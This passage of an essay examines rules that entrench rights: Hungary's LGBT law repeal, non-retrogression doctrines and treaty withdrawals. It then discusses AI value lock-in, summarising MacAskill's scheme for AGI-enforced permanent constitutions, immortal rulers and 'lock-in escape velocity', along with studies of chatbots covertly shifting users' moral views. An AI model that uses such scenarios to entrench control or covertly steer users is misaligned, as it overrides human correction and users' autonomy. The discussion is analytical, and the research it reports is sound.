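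On 13 October Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the ban on "depicting" and "promoting" homosexuality and gender change. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), the law now protects minors from content that can "seriously impair" their development, and Fidesz accused the government of "neutering" the original law under EU pressure.

The repeal removed most of the legal ground for banning Pride, because the assembly law had relied on the 2021 prohibition. But it changed only a statute. The clause that puts children's protection above freedom of assembly came from the Fifteenth Amendment, and neither the Seventeenth Amendment nor the October vote removed it. Uitz had argued in May that full compliance with the EU ruling would also require repealing the constitutional provisions. A later government could therefore bring back the ban with an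 ordinary law and find support for it in the constitution. It might not need a new law if officials and judges decided that a Pride march could impair a child's "moral development", a phrase still in the revised text.

Other restrictions remained. *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law* (Ellerton, 2026) notes that the state still did not recognise transgender people's gender. In September Magyar had announced plans to change an adoption law that in effect excludes same-sex couples.

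### What a higher threshold would have done

Hungary's constitution was easy to rewrite in 2010, and the natural remedy is to make amendment harder. As a rough test of that remedy, the table shows how many members voted for each measure in the following years and whether that would have met a higher requirement.

| Vote | In favour | Share of all seats | Three-quarters? | Four-fifths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
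| Fundamental Law, 2011 | 262 of 386 | 67.9% | No | No |
| "Child protection" law, 2021 | 157 of 199 | 78.9% | Yes | No |
| Fifteenth Amendment, 2025 | 140 of 199 | 70.4% | No | No |
| Seventeenth Amendment, 2026 | 139 of 199 | 69.8% | No | No |
| Repeal of the 2021 provisions, 2026 | 139 of 199 | 69.8% | No | No |

The value of a higher threshold for constitutional change depends almost entirely on when it takes effect. If a three-quarters rule had been in force from 2010, Fidesz could not have imposed the Fundamental Law alone. Hungary would probably have kept its old constitution and a Constitutional Court that could strike down the 2021 law, leaving Tisza with much less to repair. But if Fidesz had raised the threshold to three-quarters after adopting its own constitution, Tisza would have been nine votes short of changing it.

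The 2021 law is the most worrying entry. As an ordinary law it needed only a simple majority, but nearly four-fifths of parliament voted for it, including the formerly far-right party Jobbik, while most of the opposition stayed away. Had such laws needed a three-quarters majority, parliament could still have passed the restrictions in 2021 but could not have repealed them in 2026. This is McGann's hard case again, a minority that few parties want as a partner. The comparison is imperfect because parties would vote differently under different rules. More of the opposition might have turned up in 2021 if its votes could have blocked the law.

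Bakó mainly blames the electoral system and wants a more proportional one, so that no party could win two-thirds of the seats by itself. That would have changed the outcome in both 2010 and 2026. With seats in proportion to votes in 2010, Fidesz would have needed a partner to amend the constitution, but Jobbik had won about 17 per cent, and together they would have had more than two-thirds. Jobbik voted against the Fundamental Law, so it would have wanted something in return for its support, and it was unlikely to ask for more rights for Roma or gay Hungarians. In 2026 Tisza and all the smaller parties together had 62 per cent of the vote, so every constitutional amendment would have needed support from Fidesz.

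Bakó's other proposals are more selective. She would abolish most cardinal laws, so that a simple majority could change pensions or taxes, and make the constitution itself harder to amend, perhaps by requiring a referendum. If the electoral system stays as it is, she would require a four-fifths majority in parliament for the rules on the Constitutional Court's membership, and she would write those rules so that the opposition gains nothing by boycotting appointments. Voters would have to approve changes to the election law. Her approach resembles the argument for protecting the means of correction before any particular policy, and it would have obstructed the first steps Fidesz took, before it targeted minorities.

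Referendums are a less certain safeguard for an unpopular group. In April 2022 Orbán's government held one on gay and transgender content for children, and most of those who cast a valid vote backed the government. The result was void because fewer than half of registered voters cast a valid ballot, after campaigners had urged people to spoil theirs. Bakó considers this 50 per cent requirement too high because it makes referendums hard to use as a check on the government. In 2022, though, it helped the minority the government was targeting.

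## Rules that allow protections to grow but not shrink

A higher voting threshold would have made Hungary's restrictions on gay and transgender content harder to pass in 2021, but also harder to repeal in 2026. A *one-way rule* lets lawmakers extend a protection but not reduce it, so it would have obstructed only the 2021 vote.

A rule that allows protections to grow but not shrink seems to resolve the tension between correction and backsliding, because a society can still correct an error by protecting people it had neglected but cannot withdraw the protection later. Unlike an unamendable clause, which usually fixes one principle permanently, a one-way rule can make each new protection part of the minimum. This is the selective entrenchment that did so well in the two-state model.

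Several legal systems have adopted rules of this kind:

| Rule | What it forbids | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| American Convention on Human Rights, Article 4(3) | Bringing back the death penalty | The state's law once it has abolished the penalty |
| EU court ruling of 2021 | Weakening the rule of law | The state's own earlier law |
| UN covenant on social rights | Cutting social rights without strong justification | What the state already provides |
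| US Supreme Court footnote of 1966 | Congress weakening constitutional rights | The rights the Constitution guarantees |
| US Voting Rights Act, Section 5 | Election changes that leave minority voters worse off | The election rules already in force |

### Executions, judges and social spending

The American Convention on Human Rights, a 1969 treaty among states of the Americas, lets countries with the death penalty keep it for the most serious crimes. But they may not extend it to new crimes, and under Article 4(3) a country that has abolished it may not bring it back. Each country can therefore move toward abolition at its own pace. A later *Protocol to the American Convention on Human Rights*, for states willing to give up executions, cites as one reason that an execution "forecloses the correction of judicial error". These rules take an option away from legislators while preserving courts'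 chance to free someone they wrongly convicted.

Peru's 1993 constitution extended the death penalty to terrorism. In 1994 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that a state violates the American Convention on Human Rights by enacting a law that plainly conflicts with it. Peru kept the clause but has not executed anyone under it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union established the EU's version of this rule in *Repubblika* (2021). Repubblika, a Maltese association, had challenged the appointment of new judges in April 2019 because Malta's prime minister had the decisive say. The court reasoned that countries must respect the rule of law to join the EU, so they must go on respecting it as members. A member state therefore may not change its law in a way that causes "a reduction in the protection of the value of the rule of law", as quoted in The Shift News' *EU court ruling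 on judicial appointments leaves door open for future claims*.

Malta still won the case. Agence Europe's *Malta's system for appointing judges complies with EU law, Court confirms* explains that the appointment system was already in Malta's constitution when the country joined in 2004. Malta improved the system in 2016 by adding an independent committee to assess candidates. This rule requires less of a country that joined with weak courts than of one that joined with strong ones, although EU law also sets some minimum standards for all members.

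The UN covenant on economic, social and cultural rights requires states to realise rights such as health, education and housing progressively, as far as their resources allow. In 1990 the committee that monitors the covenant added a presumption against cutbacks, so a government that deliberately makes one must show that it considered the cut carefully and had good reason. During the austerity of 2012 the committee's chair explained that cuts should be temporary, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and should leave a minimum core of each right intact. This is the mildest of the five rules. It allows for recessions, but a government can usually find some justification, and the committee cannot force it to reverse a cut.

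### A power to expand rights but not dilute them

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 forbade American states to turn voters away for not knowing English if they had completed sixth grade in a Puerto Rican school that taught in another language. This overrode New York's English literacy test for those voters. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar test in 1959, but in 1966 it upheld the new provision by seven votes to two. In *Katzenbach v. Morgan*, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court held that Congress may pass laws to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equality even against state laws that no court has found unconstitutional.

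In *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966), Justice John Harlan objected that if Congress can decide for itself what equality requires, it can also decide that equality requires less than the courts have said. Justice William Brennan answered in footnote 10 of the majority opinion that the Fourteenth Amendment gives Congress power to *enforce* its guarantees, and therefore "no power to restrict, abrogate, or dilute these guarantees". Congress could not, for example, authorise states to segregate their schools.

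Brennan's answer works for segregated schools, where nobody could seriously describe the law as enforcing equality. It does not say who decides when people disagree about whether a law enforces equality, which was Harlan's main concern. Most commentators think the Court rejected Brennan's broad view of Congress's power in 1970, according to EBSCO's *Katzenbach v. Morgan*. In 1997 the Court held that Congress may remedy violations of a right but may not redefine the right. The Court therefore met Harlan's objection by limiting Congress's power to expand rights as well as its power to shrink them.

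### The rise and fall of the retrogression test

Before 1965, some southern states passed a new discriminatory voting rule when a federal court struck down an old one. Each new rule stayed in force until somebody proved in court that it was discriminatory. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act reversed the burden of proof by requiring states and counties with a record of discrimination to get approval, called *preclearance*, from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington before changing any voting rule.

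In *Beer v. United States* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act as a one-way rule. New Orleans had seven council seats, five elected by district and two by the whole city. About 35 per cent of its registered voters were Black, but no Black candidate had won a seat between 1960 and 1970. A new map gave Black voters a majority in one district, whereas before they had a clear majority in none. A lower court rejected the map because Black voters' share of the electorate corresponded to about 2.4 of the seven seats and they would probably win only one. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Section 5 prohibited *retrogression* and that a map that improved Black voters' position could not be retrogressive. It did not review the two citywide seats, because they had existed since 1954 and the city was not changing them.

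The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the test further in *Reno v. Bossier Parish School Board* (2000). About a fifth of the people in Bossier Parish, Louisiana, were Black, but none of its 12 school board districts had a Black majority. The local NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had proposed a plan that included some. The Court held that Section 5 allowed a map drawn with a discriminatory purpose, as long as the map did not leave minority voters worse off than before and was not meant to. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Section 5 "prevents nothing but backsliding" (quoted in Education Week, 2000).

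A rule against backsliding does least for people who have never had much protection. Bossier Parish had no majority-Black districts to lose, so a districting plan with none didn't violate the rule. Congress partly fixed this in 2006 by requiring officials to reject any voting change with a discriminatory purpose.

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed preclearance, reasoning that it relied on decades-old data and the South had changed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that this was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Section 5 survived, but without a formula it applied almost nowhere. According to Teaching American History's *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, Congress did not update the formula in the following decade.

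That left Section 2 of the Act, which covers the whole country and old rules as well as new ones. Since 1982 it had prohibited voting rules that *result* in minority voters having less opportunity than others to elect the candidates they want. On 29 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court severely narrowed it in *Louisiana v. Callais*, by six votes to three. A violation now requires circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026) argues that a state can nearly always answer by pointing to a partisan motive. Louisiana, where about a third of the people are Black, soon eliminated one of its two majority-Black congressional districts, and Alabama and Tennessee also adopted new maps.

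Section 5 might not have saved Louisiana's district even if it had still been working, because a one-way rule protects only gains that judges accept as lawful. The change looks like the kind that the retrogression test once blocked. But the Court had just held the map with two such districts unconstitutional, and it had ruled in 1997 that an unconstitutional map cannot serve as the baseline.

### Treaties without an exit

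A state can escape most treaty obligations by leaving the treaty. The American Convention on Human Rights allows this, and Trinidad and Tobago gave notice of withdrawal in 1998 because the convention's complaints procedure was delaying executions. The UN covenant on civil and political rights, which protects rights such as free speech and fair trials, has no withdrawal clause, but North Korea tried to leave it on 23 August 1997.

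In 1997, North Korea gave notice that it was withdrawing from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), two days after a UN human rights body adopted a resolution against the country. In letters included in the United Nations' *Notification de la Republique populaire democratique de Coree* (1997), its foreign minister called the withdrawal an act of self-defence and said his government already gave its people far more freedom than the covenant required. Evatt notes in *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* that this was the first notice of withdrawal since the covenant took effect in 1976.

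The committee of experts that monitors the covenant responded that October with the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)*. Its argument has four steps:

1. When a treaty has no withdrawal clause, customary international law lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.
2. The parties did not mean to allow it. They included a withdrawal clause in an optional protocol that they negotiated at the same time, so they had not simply forgotten.
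3. The treaty's nature does not imply it either, because the covenant codifies universal rights and is not a temporary arrangement.
4. The rights belong to the people living in the territory, and a government cannot take them away by leaving the treaty.

The second step is convincing. The fourth is more ambitious and hard to reconcile with the human rights treaties that allow withdrawal, including the European convention. In a legal memorandum, the UN secretariat acknowledged those treaties but described human rights as "universal values from which no retreat should be allowed". It concluded that North Korea could withdraw only if all of the roughly 140 other parties agreed.

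North Korea repeated that it wanted to leave, but resumed reporting to the committee in late 1999. It never formally reversed its notice of withdrawal, according to 38 North's *Scrutinizing North Korea's Record on Civil and Political Rights* (2021). The no-exit rule kept the government answerable to outside experts, which has some value, but it did not give North Koreans free speech or fair trials.

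A rule against withdrawal can have more effect in a country with open political competition. The Second Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights abolishes the death penalty, and its drafters deliberately left out a withdrawal clause. The Philippines abolished the death penalty in 1987, restored it in 1993, abolished it again in 2006 and joined the protocol in 2007. In 2017 its House of Representatives voted to restore it again, but the bill stalled in the Senate, where opponents cited the protocol. The protocol may not have been decisive, but it gave them an argument that opponents in 1993 did not have.

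### Which direction is expansion?

One-way rules are much harder to apply when rights conflict. In the dispute over *Dobbs*, one side can claim to be extending protection to the foetus and the other to the woman, so a court would have to decide whose rights count before it could forbid every reduction of rights.

In 1981, opponents of abortion introduced a bill in Congress declaring that human life exists from conception and that the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of every "person" therefore includes the unborn. Relying on *Katzenbach v. Morgan*, they argued that Congress would be extending the amendment to people the courts had left out. Critics said it would be diluting a right the Court had recognised in *Roe v. Wade*. The bill never passed. Brennan's footnote 10 in *Morgan* could not have settled the dispute, because it forbids Congress to dilute rights without specifying what counts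 as dilution when two claimed rights conflict.

Article 4 of the American Convention also protects life "in general, from the moment of conception". Costa Rica's Supreme Court banned in vitro fertilisation in 2000 to protect embryos. In 2012 the Inter-American Court held that the ban violated the rights of infertile couples, and that the words "in general" allow the protection of life to increase gradually as a pregnancy develops. This reading seems sensible, but the judges had to weigh the interests at stake to reach it.

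The dispute over *Callais* is similar, although everyone involved claims to want racial equality. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that lower courts had used Section 2 to force states into "the very race-based discrimination that the Constitution forbids". The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's view that the ruling "threatens a half-century's worth of gains in voting equality". The ruling extended equality if equality means that a state must not sort voters by race, but reduced it if equality means that Black voters should have a comparable chance of electing someone they want. Kagan's view seems closer to the words Congress chose in 1982, which concern results, but a rule that equality may only grow would not decide between these two meanings.

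Drafters can avoid much of this by naming an act instead of a value. Some supporters of the death penalty say it protects future victims by deterring murderers, so they could call abolition a loss of protection. That argument is irrelevant under Article 4(3), which forbids a state to bring executions back. But a rule this precise covers only what its drafters thought to name. A broader rule, such as "Do not weaken the rule of law", also covers threats they did not foresee, but it leaves judges to decide what counts as weakening.

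### Expansions that turn out to be mistakes

A one-way rule preserves bad extensions along with good ones. A legislature that extends ten protections, with a 90 per cent chance of being right about each, will make one mistake on average. An absolute one-way rule would make that mistake permanent. Slaveholders regarded their ownership of people as a property right, so a rule that property rights may never shrink would have made abolition unlawful.

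An extension can also be right when lawmakers adopt it and become unfair later. In 1975 the Supreme Court considered the city of Richmond, Virginia, whose annexation of neighbouring land had cut the Black share of its population from 52 to 42 per cent. A strict one-way rule would have required the city either to give up the annexation or to keep giving Black residents the same proportion of council seats. The Court thought that keeping the same proportion might mean "permanently overrepresenting them", so it asked whether the new system fairly reflected the Black community's strength in the enlarged city. That test is reasonable, but under it a city could weaken a minority by annexing white suburbs.

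Despite these examples, rules that let protections grow but not shrink can still be worthwhile. In the two-state model, selective entrenchment was worthwhile at about 70 per cent confidence in the direction, and people can be far surer than that about slavery or torture. For commitments that depend on costs and circumstances, such as pensions, the presumption in the social rights covenant is a better design, because a government can still undo a mistake if it justifies doing so.

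An absolute rule may also discourage lawmakers from extending protections. A government that wants to try abolishing the death penalty for ten years cannot do so under Article 4(3), so it may prefer to keep the penalty in law and stop using it. A later government could then resume executions without having to overturn a ban.

### Leaving the landmine treaty

States can also avoid a one-way commitment by never joining it, or by withdrawing once it becomes burdensome. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel landmines. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep them, must destroy their stocks within four years and may not make reservations. Its supporters hoped the ban would only spread, but the treaty has a withdrawal clause, so it is not strictly a one-way rule.

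The Ottawa Treaty's ban on antipersonnel mines held for a long time. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines. The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using these mines.

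In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. Finland, which had joined in 2012, announced on 1 April that it would leave too, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to exit landmine ban and raise defence budget* (2025). Poland was the last of the five to leave, on 20 February 2026.

All five border Russia and justified the decision by citing the worsening security situation. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of the Finnish case by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), finds that new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine, mattered most. It also points to political shifts in the United States and Finland, and to Finland's population and economy. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty. It now plans to buy a million new ones by 2028 for about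 €100 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026).

Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of civilian casualties and wider damage to humanitarian protections. *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026) reports that campaigners have written to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers to try to stop the Finnish and Polish purchases. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, at least 84 per cent of them civilians. Those figures come from many conflicts and include other explosives, so they do not show what a marked minefield on the Finnish border would do. But armies sometimes lose control of the ground they mine or fail to keep records of it, and mines can remain dangerous for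 decades after a war.

It is hard to tell whether the withdrawals are backsliding. If mines would deter an invasion or save many lives during one, and if the armies can clear them afterwards, withdrawing might be a correction. If not, five democracies have given up a moral gain out of fear. Buchanan and Powell's theory predicts that fear of outsiders will erode such commitments, but here the threat is real. A one-way rule would have blocked the withdrawals in either case.

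Without the right to withdraw, these five countries might have stayed in the treaty, or they might have broken it openly. Finland might not have joined in 2012. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of its war with Russia, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this.

Ukraine could not simply leave the treaty, because a withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. This rule is a precommitment like Ulysses's, since it binds states when they are most tempted to use mines. But Russia's neighbours could foresee that temptation, and the wartime restriction gave them a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

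## How AI could fix values in place

Finland could leave the landmine treaty because its leaders were free to change their minds. Constitutions also depend on judges to interpret them and officials to carry them out. Some researchers think advanced AI could end this dependence on people and let whoever controls the AI keep a set of values in force for as long as civilisation lasts.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that AI could fix values in place. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that could do all the work an institution needs to survive. The paper defines *global value lock-in* in terms of an event. Before the event, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it.

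In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas in some of the cases that worry him most, the rulers could change their society but never want to. He doesn't think it helps to define lock-in as any state that persists, because a society could be stuck in a permanent cycle of boom and bust. There is also no sharp line between a large narrowing of the possibilities and a small one. He prefers to talk about *persistent path-dependence*, meaning effects that could easily have turned out otherwise, last for a good part of civilisation's remaining life, and predictably make the future better or worse.

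### A constitution that AI enforces

MacAskill illustrates the argument with a country, company or alliance that dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants to make its constitution permanent. It would:

1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give that AGI control of enforcement, either by letting it run the country or by building every police and military robot to obey the constitution and refer disputes to the AGI;
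3. store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident or attack could destroy them all;
4. reload the original AGI from time to time, to check whether the systems doing the daily work have drifted from their first goals as they learned.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The table applies the scheme to ways written constitutions have failed or changed.

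| What happens to a written constitution | Example | With AI enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Judges read the same text differently | *Dobbs*, 2022 | The original AGI settles what the text means |
| Officials stop applying it | Black voting rights in the US South after 1890 | The enforcers are machines with no wish to ignore it |
| A new ruler replaces it | Bonaparte's constitution of 1799 | A rival cannot raise an army |
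| Legislators amend it | Hungary's Fifteenth Amendment, 2025 | No change, if the text still allows amendment |

The last row matters because AI enforcement does not by itself make a constitution rigid. An AGI could enforce an easy amendment procedure or an expiry date as faithfully as an unamendable clause. But it would remove every way of changing a constitution that the text does not provide for, and some of those ways have corrected moral wrongs. The revolt in Saint-Domingue forced France's first abolition of slavery, and the United States abolished slavery only after the Confederacy lost a war. Neither kind of change could happen if every soldier were a robot that enforced the existing text.

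The scheme could work without a world power. A single country could use it at home, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it. Neither government could then withdraw as Finland did, unless the treaty allowed it.

### Rulers who never die

MacAskill describes three other ways in which values could outlast the people who now hold them.

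The first way AI could fix values in place is by making rulers immortal. Death has always limited how long a ruler's values can last. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

The second is designing successors. Children do not reliably inherit their parents' values, but people could choose the values of the AI systems they create, and perhaps eventually those of their biological children. A dictator would then hardly need surveillance, because the population would sincerely support the regime. Even without a dictator, a generation that passed on its moral views this precisely might keep young people from growing up to disagree with their elders, which is one cause of moral progress.

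The third way is self-modification. A religious zealot might choose to become unable to doubt their faith, and other people might make their political loyalties permanent because their friends expected it.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. People change theirs within a lifetime. Software doesn't die either, but people keep changing it and it "consistently rots".

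Most of these examples are weaker than they look, because the AI-enforced constitution is meant to remove the causes of change behind them. Nations change partly because new people replace old ones, and software changes because programmers rewrite it. Hanson's point about rot is stronger. Old programs often fail because the systems around them have changed, and an AGI restored from an early copy would have no information about later events. Someone would have to brief it before it could judge a new case, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence the verdict.

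### Keeping an AI's goals from drifting

Finnveden and colleagues think storing values is the easy part of keeping an AGI's values fixed, because digital error correction can preserve a file almost perfectly and copies can survive local disasters. But an AGI also has to learn, and if its values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be, new experiences might shift them.

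They suggest restoring several copies of the original, briefing each one differently, and letting them debate the case and vote. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a question, a majority of 11 copies will be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000 when their errors are independent, but as often as a single copy when they all share the same flaw.

Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in a comment on Finnveden and colleagues' post. He imagined a civilisation that had locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a new way of producing pleasure, but the argument relies on a flaw in how they all reason, and the new method produces something else. The civilisation would abandon its values while believing it was following them. Finnveden broadly agreed that this is an open question for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values,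 though such a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under different conditions and have many people and AIs review it.

An institution could also forbid any reasoning that might change its values, even if that meant halting progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues hope few would, but they accept that if careful thinkers all eventually tend towards the same values, an institution could keep different ones only by refusing to think carefully. Wei Dai doubts that anyone could build a filter that reliably recognised dangerous reasoning.

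Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. If it also had the support of most of the world's economic and military power, they say, it could then pursue its values for at least millions of years. This assumes that people first learn to give AI the goals they intend, a problem that is still unsolved. If they fail and keep building more powerful systems, the likely result is rule by AI with unintended goals rather than a return to ordinary politics.

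These claims are about what is feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues leave open whether anyone would fix values in place. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution they could not later change. MacAskill thinks events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have persistent effects of this kind, because people in power have so often tried to entrench themselves. Hanson doubts that one power could take over the world unless a single AI very rapidly outgrew everyone else.

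MacAskill replies in effect that rulers could begin with much less than permanent control. A government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". To take invented numbers, a government with a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each stage has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, but it will eventually fall. If it instead halves the risk with each new stage, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent. Permanent control therefore depends on the rulers continually finding new ways to make themselves safer, which they may not always manage.

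### Feedback between chatbots and their users

No current AI model has locked-in values in this sense, because its developers can retrain or replace it. In one year of chatbot records from 2023 and 2024, users of one website talked to three successive versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4. But retraining might contribute to a weaker form of lock-in if people take their views from chatbots and developers train the next chatbots on what those people say.

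In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests for this. They trained 18 language models on historical texts, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, to stand in for the people of the time. In one test, an AI learns values from a stand-in, the stand-in learns from the AI's answers, and the researchers compare the outcome with the values of later centuries.

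The early results showed no clear winner between AIs that tried to predict moral trends and AIs that kept up with current opinion. The texts were almost entirely in English, and the stand-ins had limited success in reproducing historical changes in values. The scoring also counts closeness to later centuries as progress, so it would reward a lasting regression. It would miss France's restoration of slavery, which lasted from 1802 to 1848, because both dates fall within the same one-century step.

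Tianyi Qiu, who led the ProgressGym project, then proposed a mechanism with a different group of colleagues. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who are trying to find the answer to a question with the help of one AI:

1. Each person gathers some evidence and tells the AI what they now believe.
2. The AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight *a*, and reports the result to them all.
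3. Each person gives the report a weight *b*, as though it were independent evidence. But it partly repeats what they told the AI, so they count their own opinion twice.
4. The AI learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle begins again.

With *n* people, each cycle multiplies the recycled confidence by *n* × *a* × *b*. Qiu and colleagues prove that if this product is below 1, everyone eventually finds the truth, and if it is above 1, they are certain not to. At 1.1, the recycled confidence grows about 117-fold in 50 cycles, while the evidence people gather for themselves grows only in proportion to time. Early mistakes therefore come to outweigh anything people learn later.

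With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. With hundreds of millions of users, almost any fixed amount of trust would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also assumes that people never talk to each other and never suspect the AI of repeating them. It shows how lock-in could happen, but not that any real chatbot is past the threshold.

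They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from an internet debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that could see all their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers had told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, the main thing that might have changed their minds.

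The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from that website and measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three version changes they could test. When they followed the most active individual users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

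They call these results preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. The messages also show only what people asked a chatbot about, and users could narrow the range of subjects they raise with it without changing any of their moral beliefs.

### Experiments on moral views

Several experiments from 2026 measure moral views more directly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, including whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text.

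Participants who chatted with a chatbot then gave more weight to personal goals, relative to social ones, than those who only read. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, and all three chatbots moved people in a similar direction. The effect had almost vanished by the next dilemma. Participants' values did not detectably become more alike, but a modest change could be missed in groups of 50.

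Chatbots told to persuade had longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were and then discussed them with chatbots. One chatbot was instructed to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Both kinds of rating moved as intended, and the shifts remained two weeks later, while conversations with a neutral chatbot had no effect. Extreme ratings often drift towards the middle without any persuasion, but the researchers report that further analysis ruled this out as the explanation. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they probably did not notice the attempt to persuade them.

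In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one chatbot rule-based moral principles and another the principle of maximising overall well-being. After discussing 20 dilemmas with one of them, 124 participants had moved towards its principles. Two weeks later the gap between the groups was still substantial, though it had fallen from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations on the rule-based measure and from 0.98 to 0.73 on the other.

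Memory may explain part of this persistence, because both studies asked people again about cases they had already discussed, whereas Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma each time. But in a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts carried over to judgements of public policies.

The two chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' study also pushed their users' views apart. Chatbots would narrow a society's moral views only if most of them leaned the same way, as the three commercial ones did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. Evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike does not show that their moral views are converging. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that entries in programming contests had become more similar in wording, but saw no sign that contestants' approaches to the problems had converged. Programming is very different from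 ethics, but moral writing could also become more similar in wording while the views behind it stay varied.

Two weeks is also short compared with the decades over which societies change their moral views. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that research on AI and uniformity usually covers single sessions or limited samples. For longer periods there are only models, such as the one in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind. In this model, everyone has a personal assistant that stores a picture of its user's values. At each step, the user's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards whatever suits current conditions and a fraction *p* towards the assistant's picture, while the picture moves a fraction *u* towards the user's present values.

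Under these rules, if conditions change at a steady speed and we ignore chance and the influence of neighbours, the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind conditions by 1 + *p*/*u*. When *p* is 0.2, an assistant that updates quickly (*u* = 0.5) makes the lag 1.4 times as long, and one that updates slowly (*u* = 0.05) makes it five times as long. If the assistant never updates, the lag keeps growing.

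Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should keep adapting to their users. But their model defines the best values as those that suit current conditions, so any delay in adopting them counts as a loss. For a French colonial official in 1802, the values that best suited current conditions were probably those of the men restoring slavery.

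## Whether fixing values in AI could be justified as protection against regression

An AI assistant that adapted to the France of 1802 would have helped officials restore slavery, while one that kept the values of 1794 would have refused. Cases like this make it tempting to fix some values in AI for good. The argument for doing so needs five premises:

1. People know that some moral gains are right, and know it well enough to fix them.
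2. Human revision puts those gains at risk.
3. AI could preserve them at an acceptable cost.
4. The people who would fix them have the standing to do so.
5. Nothing milder would protect them well enough.

Finnveden and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that some kinds of stability may be crucial for liberal democracy to survive in the long run. But they warn that a very stable institution with badly chosen, inflexible values could be an existential risk, one that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

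### Which gains are certain enough

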